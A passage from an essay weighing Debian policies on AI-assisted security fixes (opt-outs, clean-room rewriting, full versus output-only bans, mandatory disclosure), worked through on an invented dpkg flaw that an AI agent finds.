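Debian's security team already takes over when a maintainer can't or won't repair a serious flaw in time. If maintainers could opt out of AI-written code, Debian would have to decide whether the security team must follow their choice too. Requiring this could let one person's preference delay an urgent update, but exempting the team may leave maintainers looking after AI-written code they refused. Rust avoids part of this problem by letting each reviewer opt out, but on a team with about five active members, three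 refusals would leave two people to review every AI-assisted repair.

A project could also have a person write the fix from a description. One contributor reads the model's report and passes on only the facts, for instance that a function copies a message into a 512-byte space without checking its length. A second contributor, who hasn't seen the model's code, writes the fix. This resembles a clean-room process, which Dan Blanchard only approximated with chardet. It protects provenance better than retyping does, because the second contributor has no AI-written lines to copy.

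It also takes two people, so during an embargo one more person learns about the vulnerability. The effort is pointless for a two-line check, because both versions would be nearly identical. For a long repair, the project could save some of the effort by having the software around the model store its patch separately, so that nobody reading the report sees it. Once a person has written the repair, a model could compare it with the stored patch and point out cases the repair misses. GCC's rules permit this kind of review as long as nobody copies the model's lines into the repair.

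### One flaw under three rules

Suppose a volunteer has an AI agent search dpkg, Debian's package tool, for security flaws. The agent finds that dpkg uses a length written inside a package file without checking it, so a malicious package could overwrite memory when someone merely inspects it. The agent also produces a report, a test file that triggers the flaw and a thirty-line fix. The flaw and the working times are invented for illustration.

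| Step | Full ban, read strictly | Output-only ban | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The volunteer doesn't run it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Report | Nobody reports the flaw until someone else finds it | The volunteer writes the report and makes her own test file | She may send the agent's report and test file, labelled |
| Repair | Has to wait for a report | A maintainer writes it in six hours | A maintainer starts from the draft and needs four hours on average |
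| Review | Has to wait for a repair | Works as usual | The reviewer knows that a model wrote the draft |
| Release | Comes after someone else's discovery | Comes about two hours later than with disclosure | Comes first |

A full ban could discourage volunteers from even searching for flaws with an AI agent. Geiger's text prohibited contributions written "with the use or assistance of" an LLM, and a strict reader could apply that to any repair for a flaw that an agent pointed out. A careful volunteer might then not run the agent, and dpkg would stay vulnerable until an outsider or an attacker found the flaw. On a more lenient reading, she could use the agent to find the flaw and then report it, and the ban would not apply until someone wrote the repair.

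An output-only ban such as Spreemann's mainly affects the repair, which a person has to write and then adapt to the older release. It also causes a smaller problem with the report, because Spreemann's text covered everything people submit to Debian's bug tracker and made no exception for tests. The volunteer therefore couldn't simply attach the agent's test file. An exception like GCC's would solve this.

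The two hours come from the earlier formula, assuming six hours to write the repair, two to check a draft and a two-thirds chance that the draft is right. They hardly matter for one flaw, but over fifty similar flaws they would add a hundred hours of work to a small team's queue.

If mandatory disclosure changes the outcome, it does so at review. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the draft can run more tests, ask the volunteer to explain the code, or compare it with similar programs. The security team also learns from the label on the report that others may find the flaw with the same tools, which is a reason to shorten an embargo. If the volunteer leaves out the labels, the repair gets the same review as a human-written one.

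Debian could remove most of the difference between the full ban and the output-only ban by adding one sentence that expressly permits people to search with AI for flaws and to write fixes for those they find.
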